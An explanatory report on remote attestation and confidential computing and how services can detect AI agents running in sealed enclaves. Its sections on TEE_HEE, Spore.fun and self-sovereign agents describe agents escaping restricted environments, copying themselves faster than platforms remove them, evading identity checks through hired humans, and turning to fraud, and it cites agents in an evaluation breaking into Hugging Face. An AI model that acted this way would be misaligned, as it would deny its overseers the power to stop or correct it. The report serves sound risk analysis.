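# Using attestation to detect AI workloads that run in sealed cloud environments

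## Sealed computing environments and remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a computing environment prove facts about its hardware, software and settings to a distant party. It usually accompanies a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that isolates a workload's code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. Cloud companies sell the combination as "confidential computing". Customers can use attestation to check that the TEE is switched on.

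An enclave is one isolated environment that a TEE creates, whether it holds a single program or a complete virtual machine. AI models run in enclaves, and so can AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions such as calling a tool or buying something. People who run online services that such an agent contacts may want to know whether the machine's operator can inspect the environment the agent runs in. The signed reports that attestation produces can answer part of that question, but which part depends on how the hardware works.

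### What a host can read, and how a TEE stops it

A cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines at once. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system (the "guest"). A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. The physical server and the operator's software on it, including the hypervisor, make up the host. The hypervisor manages each guest's memory and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Reshetova and Bilbao write in the Linux kernel documentation, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data".

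Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and traffic on a network, but a conventional processor has to hold data unencrypted while it computes. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists a bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider and a stray crash dump among the ways this data can leak. The customer would often never find out about such a leak.

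A TEE closes this hole by combining memory encryption with access rules that the processor itself enforces. In SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), the chipmaker AMD's technology, the processor assigns each virtual machine a random encryption key when the machine starts and keeps the key in registers that software cannot read directly. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts the machine's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's private memory gets only encrypted bytes, according to the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020).

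Encryption alone would leave the guest open to tampering. In a replay attack, a malicious hypervisor could copy a page of encrypted memory and later write the old copy back, so that the guest computes with stale data. The hypervisor would not need the key to do this. SEV-SNP blocks the attack with a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The processor checks each write against the table and refuses any that does not come from the page's owner. AMD's stated aim is that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

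None of this slows programs much. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a slowdown of about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on server Java tests.

The host still has considerable power over the guest. It creates the guest and can pause it, destroy it or deny it processor time at any moment. Reshetova and Bilbao exclude such denial of service from their threat model. The guest also communicates with the outside world through shared pages that the host can read, so it must encrypt its own network traffic. Memory access patterns remain visible too, and AMD acknowledges that an observer can sometimes use them to work out which program a guest is running. AMD also considers attacks on the live memory bus by someone with physical access to the server to be out of scope.

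### The main kinds of enclave

The products on the market differ in how much they enclose and in whose word the customer has to take.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single process (one running program), even from the operating system, so the trusted part of the system can be very small. But as Gloria Z notes, early TEEs of this kind had tight memory limits and needed purpose-built software, which makes them poorly suited to large AI models.

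Confidential virtual machines are complete virtual machines with encrypted memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) both create them. A customer can move an existing web server into one without recompiling it. However, the protected boundary includes a whole guest operating system, and a flaw in that system can undo the protection.

Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), require the customer to trust the cloud company, whereas with SEV-SNP the chipmaker vouches for the enclave and the customer need not trust the cloud company's hypervisor. A Nitro enclave belongs to one of the customer's ordinary virtual machines, its "parent instance", and runs sealed off from it. AWS's hypervisor creates that separation and also generates the enclave's signed report, as AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes. The signature traces back to AWS's private certificate system.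 *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, points out that AWS commits in its service terms to keeping its operators out and that a third party has reviewed the design. Still, a Nitro report is strong evidence that the customer's administrators can't see into the enclave, but much weaker evidence that AWS can't.

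AI workloads add a further complication because most of the computing happens on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has its own cores and memory, which the main processor's memory encryption doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 GPU therefore has a confidential mode, with a separate identity for each chip and separate signed reports, so anyone checking such a system has to check both the GPU and the main processor. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, software in an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the GPU, and sends it across. The GPU decrypts it in its private memory and keeps debugging and measuring features off during the computation because they could leak the protected data.

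AI companies use enclaves to hide users' prompts and the model's answers from the operator of the machines. They also use enclaves to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when the model runs on hardware that someone else controls.

These are now ordinary commercial uses. According to Gloria Z, Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil run AI services on confidential virtual machines and have published their designs. The app on a user's phone checks the enclave's signed report, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

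### Measurements and the register rule

A machine needs a record that its software cannot rewrite to show which software it started. The record consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or settings. The hardware records each measurement when it loads the code or settings. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. Any change to the input changes the value, and nobody has a practical way to find a second input that gives the same value.

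The traditional place to keep measurements is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The *Trusted Platform Module Summary* (2008), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the specification, says a TPM stores keys, passwords and certificates and can also hold measurements of the platform. Unlike a TEE, a TPM doesn't run the customer's workload or hide its memory, so a server can use a TPM to attest to its boot while its operator can still read the workload's memory.

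A TPM has little storage, so it folds a long series of measurements into a single register. The register starts at zero, and each new measurement updates it by this rule:

**new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)**

Consider a boot in two steps. The firmware measures the bootloader, then starts it. The bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), then starts that. Call the two measurements B and K:

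- After step one, the register holds R1 = hash(0 followed by B).
- After step two, it holds R2 = hash(R1 followed by K).

In a toy example, the "hash" writes the old two-digit value and the new two-digit measurement side by side as one number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If B is 23 and K is 58, step one squares 0023 and leaves 44. Step two squares 4458 and leaves 16, the value that a correct boot produces.

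Now suppose an attacker changes the kernel slightly and its measurement becomes 59. Step two squares 4459 and leaves 9. Or suppose the same two pieces load in the opposite order. Then step one squares 0058 and leaves 66, step two squares 6623, and the register ends at 50. Both the content and the order of the boot have left their mark on the final value. (Anyone could forge this toy hash with a pocket calculator. The one in Nitro Enclaves, SHA-384, produces values of 384 bits.)

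AWS's documentation gives a real value of the same form. One Nitro register identifies the parent instance, and a customer can compute its value in advance by hashing 48 zero bytes, which correspond to the empty register, followed by the instance's ID. For the sample ID i-1234567890abcdef0, the result begins 08f996b5.

The bootloader hashes the kernel before the kernel runs its first instruction, so a malicious kernel can't prevent its own hash from being recorded. It can't remove the hash afterwards either, because each update to the register is a one-way hash, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. It can only add further measurements, which don't return the register to the expected value.

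A verifier seldom relies on the final value alone. The Linux company Red Hat explains in a series of articles on confidential computing that frequent changes to components make the number of acceptable final values grow rapidly. Sensible verifiers therefore also ask for the log of individual measurements. They apply the update rule to the log, check that the result matches the signed register value, and then judge each component separately.

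Confidential virtual machines can combine these registers with the TEE's own report. In SEV-SNP, the chip measures the virtual machine's initial code and data, typically its firmware. A software TPM can then run in a protected part of the virtual machine and record the later stages of startup. A verifier can use the hardware report to check the software TPM, then use the TPM's records to check what loaded after it.

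### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a company starts a confidential virtual machine on rented AMD hardware. The machine's disk is encrypted, and the key sits on a server that the company controls. Before handing over the key, that server needs to know that it is talking to the right software in a real enclave. The exchange, which follows the accounts in *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* and by Red Hat, goes like this:

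1. The virtual machine asks for its disk key. The company's verifier replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks the hardware for a report that contains the result.
3. AMD's security processor, a separate microcontroller on the chip, writes the report. It includes the measurement of the virtual machine's initial code, and the security processor signs it with a key unique to that chip. This signed report is the evidence, also known as a quote.
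4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain behind it. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain owner. Here a certificate says that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD chip, and the chain of signatures leads up to a root key of AMD's that the verifier already holds.
5. The verifier recomputes the hash from step 2 with the nonce that it sent, and compares.
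6. It compares the measurement with the known good value for the company's software image.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the disk key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the holder of the private key, inside the enclave, can open it.

Each check prevents a specific attack. If the verifier didn't check the certificate chain, an attacker could make up a report and sign it with their own key. If it didn't check the nonce, they could save a valid report, change the software, and then send the old report again. If it didn't check the measurement, it would establish only that a genuine AMD chip is running some software. The public key in step 2 ties the report to one session, so an impostor can't use someone else's report without the matching private key. All of these checks assume that the chip's signing key has stayed secret, because anyone who had it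 could forge reports.

### Who does what

Engineers describe such exchanges using terms from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but it has only "Informational" status, so it is not binding. It defines roles for the parties in an exchange.

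The **attester** produces the evidence. In the example, the attester is the virtual machine together with AMD's security processor. Several components often share the role. A TPM, for instance, records only what other software sends it.

The **verifier** checks the evidence against known good values and a policy. The **relying party** uses the verifier's result to decide what to grant. Here the relying party is the key server, which grants a disk key.

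The **endorser**, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence. In the example, AMD does this with its certificates. Someone must also supply the known good measurements, which RFC 9334 calls reference values. A company does this for its own software image.

One organisation can fill several roles. A service might run its own verifier, for example. If it pays another firm to do the checking, it has to trust that firm as well as the chipmaker.

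The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and waits for the result. Red Hat prefers the second model for confidential computing, mainly because a relying party that requests a new result each time can cut off access at any time, for example after someone finds a new hardware flaw.

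Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a quality of the attester that evidence helps to assess, while trust is a choice the relying party makes. A bank, for example, can refuse a machine access to its systems even if the machine sends a valid report. If a system fails the check or cannot attest, they suggest that its owner could take it out of service or flag it for repair, or that the relying party could admit it with fewer privileges.

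## What makes an agent unobservable or untraceable

How much of an agent's activity can be observed depends on who is observing it. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the company that owns the server can't read the machine's memory. The developer wrote the agent's code and may also receive its logs. A service that the agent calls, such as an online shop, receives little besides the agent's requests, which would be the same if the agent ran on a laptop. A public authority may see nothing until it orders one of these parties to hand over records.

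So "unobservable" means little until someone names the party that can't observe. The word also tends to cover four different properties:

- **Confidential:** a named party can't read certain data, such as a user's prompts or a private key.
- **Opaque:** a named party can't inspect the environment, so it can't see how the agent inside behaves.
- **Untraceable:** the service that deals with the agent can't link it to a known machine and to a person or organisation that answers for it.
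- **Unstoppable:** nobody can end it.

Confidentiality and opacity are the easiest properties to confuse. A program can keep a password confidential without being opaque, because its developer can publish the source code and let outsiders see the rules it follows. Publishing the code reveals less about how an AI agent will behave, because the same code can behave very differently depending on what the agent has stored in its memory.

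*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) calls an agent sovereign when no single party can end it, and traces this to where the agent runs. If it runs on an ordinary cloud server, the provider can delete it. If it runs in an enclave on a network of independently owned machines, and it alone controls its wallet, perhaps no single party can end it. The paper distinguishes sovereignty from autonomy, which means acting without constant human direction. A cloud agent could work by itself for weeks, and its provider could still end it by closing the account.

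A TEE on its own does little to keep an agent running, because the host can still switch the enclave off. An agent becomes hard to stop when it has other machines to run on and money to pay for them.

### Cases that pull the properties apart

A bank might use a model to answer customers' questions about their accounts and run it in confidential virtual machines on rented servers. The cloud company can't read the questions or the answers, so the service is opaque to the host. The bank's staff may still see much of the activity, depending on which records their software sends out of the enclave. The service is easy to trace to the bank, whose name is on the app and whose billing details the cloud company has. A regulator can ask the bank how the model treated a customer, and either company can switch the service off.

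An agent can run on a home desktop computer using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) contrasts such setups with the more usual arrangement, in which the agent calls a model over the internet and the company that runs the model can halt the agent by banning the account it uses. The desktop agent needs no such account. Its owner can read everything it does and shut it down, but the operator of a website it visits sees only what arrives over the network.

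An agent running on a computer in its owner's spare room is opaque to the website it visits even without a TEE, because websites have never been able to look inside their visitors' computers. A service that worries about this opacity would have had the same problem long before confidential computing. The agent may also be untraceable to the website, though the police could perhaps find its owner through the internet provider.

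An agent that leaves a public record can also be hard to trace. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose rules sit on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. On 2 August 2026 its makers permanently gave up the power to change those rules, so the agent is "unstoppable" only in the sense that nobody can rewrite them. The agent's key signs every step that the blockchain accepts, so anyone can attribute the record to that key. But *Internalising the Identity Primitive* acknowledges that the signatures don't identify a human operator or a physical host, and that an operator who holds the key can act as the agent.

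### TEE_HEE

In October 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a team connected with the blockchain firm Flashbots, built TEE_HEE, an agent on X (formerly Twitter) that was supposed to operate outside its makers' control. They wanted to be able to prove that no human was altering its posts. A chatbot called Truth Terminal had become famous on X earlier that year, but a human had to copy its words into the posts, so followers had to take the operator's word that nobody was editing them.

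The makers had to hand over an X account that they controlled, in such a way that they couldn't take it back. They ran their program in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, and the handover went like this:

1. The program opened a web browser inside the enclave and asked the makers for the address and password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then set a new password that it had generated itself.
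2. It logged in to the X account and changed that password as well. It replaced the linked email address with the one from step 1, then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an access token, a credential that lets software read and post without the password. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

Deleting the linked phone number prevented developers from using it to ask X for a password reset, and deleting open sessions prevented them from continuing to post. The makers chose the email provider Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery method.

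The wallet was much simpler. Whoever holds the private key to an address on the Ethereum blockchain controls the money there, so the program generated a key inside the enclave and never sent it out.

Right after the password change, the program requested a quote from the hardware and put the X account's name in it. Besides the usual measurement and signature, the quote showed whether the firmware was up to date. An outsider could read the published source code, build the same image and compare its measurement with the one in the quote. If they matched, and if the code requested the quote only after changing the passwords, the outsider could conclude that the enclave had taken over the named account. This check takes work, and the makers' announcement didn't make it easier. It has "TODO" in three places where a reader would look for the quote or the images, although it links to the measurement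 at the end.

Part of the agent ran outside the enclave. The program sent its model queries to OpenRouter, a commercial service, and Nous Research acknowledges relying on that service to run them faithfully. Someone with control of OpenRouter could have changed what the agent said without changing the enclave's measurement. X and Cock.li also kept control of their own servers, so X could still have suspended the agent's account.

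The makers kept two guardrails. They could unplug the one machine that ran the agent, which was their only control over it during the first week because the virtual machine had no administrator login. Seven days after launch, the program would also print the account's credentials to a debug log so that they could take the account back. An attestation quote from launch day is therefore not evidence of who wrote a post in the second week.

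TEE_HEE had few of the four properties, despite the talk of setting it free. It kept its credentials confidential for a week, and nobody could inspect its memory while it ran. But anyone could read its code and posts, and the organisations behind it publicly identified themselves and could shut it down at any time.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun added ways for agents to earn money and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out TEE computing on independently owned machines, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent had a memory, an X account and a wallet. The agent issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, and used the proceeds to pay for its enclave. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could launch "child" agents with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, for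 example 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of the experiment, based on 17,214 posts by the original agent, its descendants' blockchain transactions and two interviews with the core developers. The agents posted, raised money and reproduced as designed. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

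The project had human help. Automated traders known as "snipers" watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought each child agent's coins before anyone else could. The developers responded with a patch, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and then with another. Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the survival of later generations. Phala's promotional page nevertheless lists evolution "without human intervention" among the project's benefits.

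Public code gives only limited information about an agent, as Adam and Eve show. They started from identical code, but when a developer proposed adding community suggestions to their offspring after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected human involvement and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the different memories the language model was drawing on, and they don't claim that either agent had intentions.

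The case study describes a "kill switch" with which Spore.fun's developers could end any agent at will. X could also suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer interface. But in February 2026, Hu and Rong wrote in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents. Unless the developers gave up the switch in between, one of these statements is wrong. The case study deserves more weight because it included months of observation and interviews with the people who ran the system.

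The Spore.fun case study is evidence only that one agent paid its own bills for about five months, on a platform whose developers could have shut it down at any time. Later writers treat it as proof that unstoppable agents already exist. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, cites it for agents that run "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

### What a self-sustaining agent would need

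Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what it would take for an agent to keep itself going without any human. They present this as risk analysis and say they don't advocate building one. They describe four levels:

1. A human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by stopping the process or cancelling its credentials.
2. The agent controls its own funds and breaks even, meaning that its expected revenue is at least as high as its operating costs. Its host can still shut it down.
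3. The agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them. It persists if it starts new copies faster than others remove them. If platforms removed three copies a day and the agent started four, the family of copies would grow even though no single copy was safe.
4. The agent also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategies, so that it can keep earning when platforms change their rules.

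None of these levels requires a TEE. An agent that copied itself faster than people could remove it would be hard to stop even if everyone could read its memory.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that give a rough idea of the margins at level 2. A LinkedIn post describes an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Running it continuously for a week at that price would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for server rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. But the figures come from different systems, and it's far from clear that one agent could achieve both.

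Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They point to the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work successfully. Agents also tend to build on their own early mistakes during long tasks, and they can lose abilities when they modify themselves. There is also no good benchmark that counts an agent's costs as well as its earnings.

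The 2.5% figure is probably out of date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) cites measurements by the research organisation METR in which the length of task that leading agents can complete alone has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing. The survey uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down. Someone could release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

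The survey reports that existing models can create a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine. Spreading to outside machines is harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models completed many of the steps, such as setting up cloud servers and writing programs that spread themselves, but couldn't carry out the whole sequence and had particular trouble with identity verification. An agent that can't pass a cloud company's identity check may have nowhere to copy itself, so for now an agent without an accountable human behind it may be easier to stop.

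An agent's money is another weak point. Allen and colleagues note that automated payment systems for agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. They add that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent that kept its savings in stablecoins could therefore lose them overnight, even though, as Qu and colleagues stress, nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain itself.

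The money could also lead an investigator back to a person. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer or to pay the developer a kind of tax, because developers will want a return.

Agents can do serious damage without copying their weights or trying to get replacement computing power. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary on the incident, calls those agents rogue but not sovereign because they did neither. The commentary predicts that sovereign agents will come "sooner or later", but so far nobody has observed one.

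### Why people want such agents, and what could go wrong

Hu and colleagues interviewed founders, developers and experts about why people put agents beyond human control. The motives they found include resistance to censorship, privacy and community ownership. Many supporters trust these agents more than ordinary ones because no operator can secretly manipulate them. For example, members of a shared investment fund can't watch a human treasurer all day, and the treasurer could steal the money. If an enclave holds the keys and the members can check the code, they have less need to trust any one person.

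Developers also have commercial reasons to build such agents. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't depend on one platform is less exposed to account suspensions and policy changes, so it may earn more over time. Other developers may release one just to see what happens, which is roughly how Qu and colleagues describe the beginnings of Bitcoin.

An enclave keeps the operator from tampering with an agent, but strangers can still manipulate the agent through what they write to it. This weakens the case for trusting an agent on the grounds that nobody can manipulate it. Trolls on Spore.fun manipulated an agent without breaking any hardware. They found that if they repeated an insult often enough, it entered the agent's memory and the agent began to echo it.

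An enclave also keeps people from correcting the agent's faults. Language models make things up, carry biases and sometimes deceive, and Hu and colleagues warn that sealing in a flawed agent can make the harm worse, especially if nobody has a kill switch. They recommend flexible fail-safes. TEE_HEE's seven-day timer was a simple fail-safe with little downside for the experiment.

An agent's incentives could cause more harm than its faults. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent that has to pay its own running costs might find that fraud earns more than honest work, even if its developer meant no harm. It could refine its methods over time and hire people through online platforms for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues think that safety training would reduce this risk but not remove it.

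A victim might then have nobody to sue. Hu and Rong examine the layers that such an agent depends on and find that everyone involved has a reason to deny responsibility. The machine's owner can't see what the enclave is doing, and neither can the chipmaker, which designed it that way. The agent has no legal personality, so a court can't fine it. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic where a developer is known or still collects the profits, as with TEE_HEE and Spore.fun, but it would fit an agent that someone released anonymously.

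A traceable agent could also become untraceable later. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), an openly speculative paper, describes an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies or loses the keys. Nothing on the blockchain would mark the change. The paper includes an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, and then describes how an agent could evade it. The agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and registers a fictitious human as its heir, in effect inheriting itself. The register would then show a verified owner who does not exist.

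## How attestation shows that a workload runs in an enclave

The chip signs every value in an attestation report, but some of those values come from the host or from the software inside the enclave. AMD's reports, for example, have a 32-byte field for the host to fill in. If a host wrote "inspected and approved" there, the chip would sign those words along with the rest, and the signature would show only that the host had written them. So anyone using a report to check whether a workload is sealed, and from whom, has to know where each field comes from.

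### What an SEV-SNP report contains

An SEV-SNP report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the position and meaning of every field.

The guest policy matters most for secrecy. It is a set of on-off settings that the guest's owner supplies when the machine starts, and nobody can change it while the machine exists. Bit 19 controls debugging. If it is 1, the host can use one command to tell the security processor to decrypt any 4-kilobyte block of the guest's memory with the guest's key and return the contents. Another command lets the host write to the guest's encrypted memory. If bit 19 is 0, both commands fail with an error.

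Bit 19 of the policy is a configuration claim, meaning a statement in the evidence about a setting. It shows whether debugging is allowed, which would let the host read an otherwise sealed machine at will. A verifier can check the bit from the policy's value. For example, a policy of 30000 in hexadecimal (base 16) has only bits 16 and 17 set, so debugging is off. Bit 16 allows a processor core to run two threads at once, and bit 17 is always 1. Allowing debugging would add 80000 and make the policy B0000.

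Bit 18 allows a migration agent. Migration moves a running virtual machine to another server, and the agent is a second SEV-SNP machine that handles the move. When the host migrates a guest, the firmware sends the agent the guest's saved state, including several of its keys, over an encrypted channel. AMD lets the agent decide where that state may go. A malicious agent could therefore give away the guest's secrets, and AMD counts the agent among the things the guest's owner has to trust. The guest's report includes an identifier for the agent, so a verifier can ask for the agent's report as well. A guest that starts without an agent has to shut down before it can move to another server.

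The launch measurement is a 384-bit hash. The firmware adds each piece of initial memory to the hash as the hypervisor loads it, and fixes the result just before the guest first runs. Every report from that guest contains the same launch measurement, whatever software the guest installs later.

An owner can spare verifiers from keeping a list of measurements by signing an "identity block" that contains the expected measurement and policy. The firmware compares the block with what the hypervisor loaded, and the launch fails if they differ. The report then includes a hash of the owner's public key, which stays the same from one software release to the next.

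Host data is a 32-byte field that the host's hypervisor fills at launch. The firmware copies it into every later report without interpreting it. The host could enter the hash of a settings file, for example, and the software inside the enclave could refuse to start unless the file it received had that hash. To rely on this check, a verifier has to recognise the software that performs it.

The guest fills the 64-byte report data field, usually with a hash of the verifier's nonce and a public key. On firmware that supports it, the host can also request a report about a guest without the guest's cooperation. The firmware marks this report as requested by the host and fills the report data with zeros. A cloud company can use it to show an outsider that a guest on its server runs with debugging off, even if the guest never attests. However, the outsider can't tell how old the report is, because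 it contains no nonce.

Several fields give the versions of the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the processor's microcode (its lowest-level internal software). The host can report an older version than the one installed but never a newer one, because old firmware can't derive the signing key for a later version. The chip derives that key from its own secret and the version numbers.

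The 64-byte chip identifier is relevant to tracing but not to secrecy. An operator can set up a server to leave it blank. A cloud company can also load a signing key that AMD issues to the whole company, instead of using the chip's unique key.

The host can turn signing off. The report then has zeros in place of the signature, and a flag shows that the host has blocked the use of the chip's key. A verifier that read the debug bit without checking the signature would accept the report, even though anyone could have written such a report.

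### One report, changed a field at a time

Suppose an agent asks an online service for an access key and presents an SEV-SNP report with the values from Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token*: debugging off, migration off, host data all zeros, and a launch measurement that begins 04a170f3. The signature is valid and the firmware is current. The report data matches the service's nonce and the public key the agent is using for the connection, but the service has never seen the launch measurement before.

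The service can conclude that its connection ends inside a genuine SEV-SNP machine and that the host can't use the debug commands to read the machine's memory. This establishes that the environment is sealed, but doesn't identify what is running inside it.

The host can't see inside the environment, but others may be able to. The unknown software might include an administrator login or upload a copy of its memory to a website every hour. The agent might also run outside the enclave, which could contain only a small relay program that holds the private key and passes every message on to an agent on somebody's laptop.

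Each of the following changes starts again from the original report:

- **Debugging is on.** The host can read the guest's memory, so the environment is no longer sealed from it. The host can also write to that memory, which means that even a familiar measurement would say little about the code that is running now.
- **The measurement is a known one.** The service now knows what software the enclave started with. If the source code is public, it can find out whether that software has an administrator login or works as a relay. How well this predicts an agent's behaviour is a harder question.
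- **The policy allows migration, and the report includes an agent's identifier.** The guest is as sealed as the agent is trustworthy. The service should ask for the agent's report and put it through the same checks.
- **The report data doesn't match.** The report describes a real enclave, but perhaps not the one at the other end of the connection. An agent on a laptop could have copied it from a machine that someone rented for an hour last month.
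- **The host requested the report.** A sealed guest existed on that chip when the host asked. Nothing connects this guest with the agent, since the report data is all zeros.
- **The host data contains some value other than zeros.** The service's conclusion stays the same. It doesn't know what the value means, and it doesn't know whether the software inside ever looks at it.
- **The firmware is an old version with a published flaw.** The debug bit may still be 0, but an attacker might have used the flaw to get around it. A bad enough flaw could let the attacker forge the entire report.
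- **The chip identifier is blank.** The environment is as sealed as before. The service just has less to go on if it later wants to find the machine.
- **The signature is all zeros.** The service has learned nothing.

Only the debug bit directly indicates that the host can read the memory. The measurement identifies what started inside, and the report data shows whether the report belongs to this conversation. To guard against sealed environments with unknown contents, a service would have to check the signature first, then all three.

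### Intel TDX

Intel's reports contain the same kinds of information in different fields. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA define these fields in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft internet standard that is still in progress.

Intel uses eight bytes of attributes where AMD uses a guest policy. Bit 0 is the debug bit, and when it is 1, the hypervisor can access the guest's private memory and the state of its processors, according to the documentation of QEMU, an open-source program that runs virtual machines. Intel explains that a confidential virtual machine can use debugging and performance-monitoring features only if its creator authorised them at the start. The report includes both settings.

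Unlike an SEV-SNP report, TDX has built-in registers for what happens after launch. The register MRTD holds the measurement of the machine's initial contents, much like AMD's launch measurement. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start empty, and guest software adds measurements to them while the machine runs. They follow the same kind of update rule as TPM registers. Two machines with the same firmware but different kernels typically have the same MRTD and differ in one of the RTMRs.

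A verifier has to recognise MRTD before it can trust the run-time registers. The guest's own software decides which measurements to add to those registers, so a malicious first stage could load a modified kernel and record the hash of a genuine one, and the hardware would still sign the result. To prevent this, the first stage must be known and must always measure the next piece of software before starting it.

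Software chooses the value of the configuration identifier, MRCONFIGID, and the hardware only copies it into the report. Kostal and colleagues describe it as a "software-defined ID" for settings such as those of the operating system. It looks like a measurement because it is also 48 bytes long and its name starts with "MR". Software also chooses the values of MROWNER, for the machine's owner, and MROWNERCONFIG, for the workload's settings. All three fields resemble AMD's host data, and a verifier should treat them with the same caution.

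The report also contains a measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps the hypervisor out of the guests, along with its security version number. The verifier looks these up and adds a status, a date and the numbers of any security advisories that apply. This lookup matters because flaws in the module can make the report unreliable. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel examined 29 possible lines of attack on TDX and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke the central guarantee that guests stay confidential and intact, by letting an attacker either forge a guest's attestation data or take over the whole module. On a machine with flaws like these, an attacker could make the debug attribute read 0 regardless of its true value.

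### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro report relies on several platform configuration registers (PCRs). Automata Network's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* lists them: PCR0 is the hash of the enclave's whole image, PCR1 covers the Linux kernel and the startup code, and PCR2 covers the application. PCR3 identifies the parent instance's access role, and PCR4 identifies the instance. PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image, so a relying party can accept any release from a developer it trusts without needing a new PCR0 for each one.

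The signed report indicates the debug setting indirectly. According to AWS, every PCR in the report is zero if the customer starts the enclave in debug mode or attaches a console to it.

In debug mode PCR0 is all zeros, so a relying party that expects the PCR0 value of one particular image will refuse the enclave. A service that only checks whether an agent runs in some enclave has no expected value to compare. The certificates still lead back to AWS and the signature is still valid in debug mode, so this service would count a debug enclave as a sealed one unless its developers had made it test for zeros.

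Much as in the SEV-SNP example, a report with an unfamiliar, nonzero PCR0 supports the conclusion that the enclave is sealed from the customer's parent instance and that its contents are unidentified. A verifier still has to rely on AWS's word that the enclave is also sealed from AWS.

### How a cloud turns evidence into readable claims

Few online shops want to parse 1,184 bytes of binary data or keep track of three manufacturers' certificates. Cloud companies therefore run attestation services that check the evidence and issue a token, a short signed text with named claims. Anyone with the service's public key can check the token. Google Cloud also issues tokens that a relying party can check offline against a root certificate.

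This is convenient, but it makes the cloud company the verifier, and that company often also owns the host. Its token is therefore weak reassurance to anyone worried that the host's owner can see inside the enclave. Kostal and colleagues include an optional claim that carries the full original evidence, so that a sceptical relying party could check the manufacturer's signature itself.

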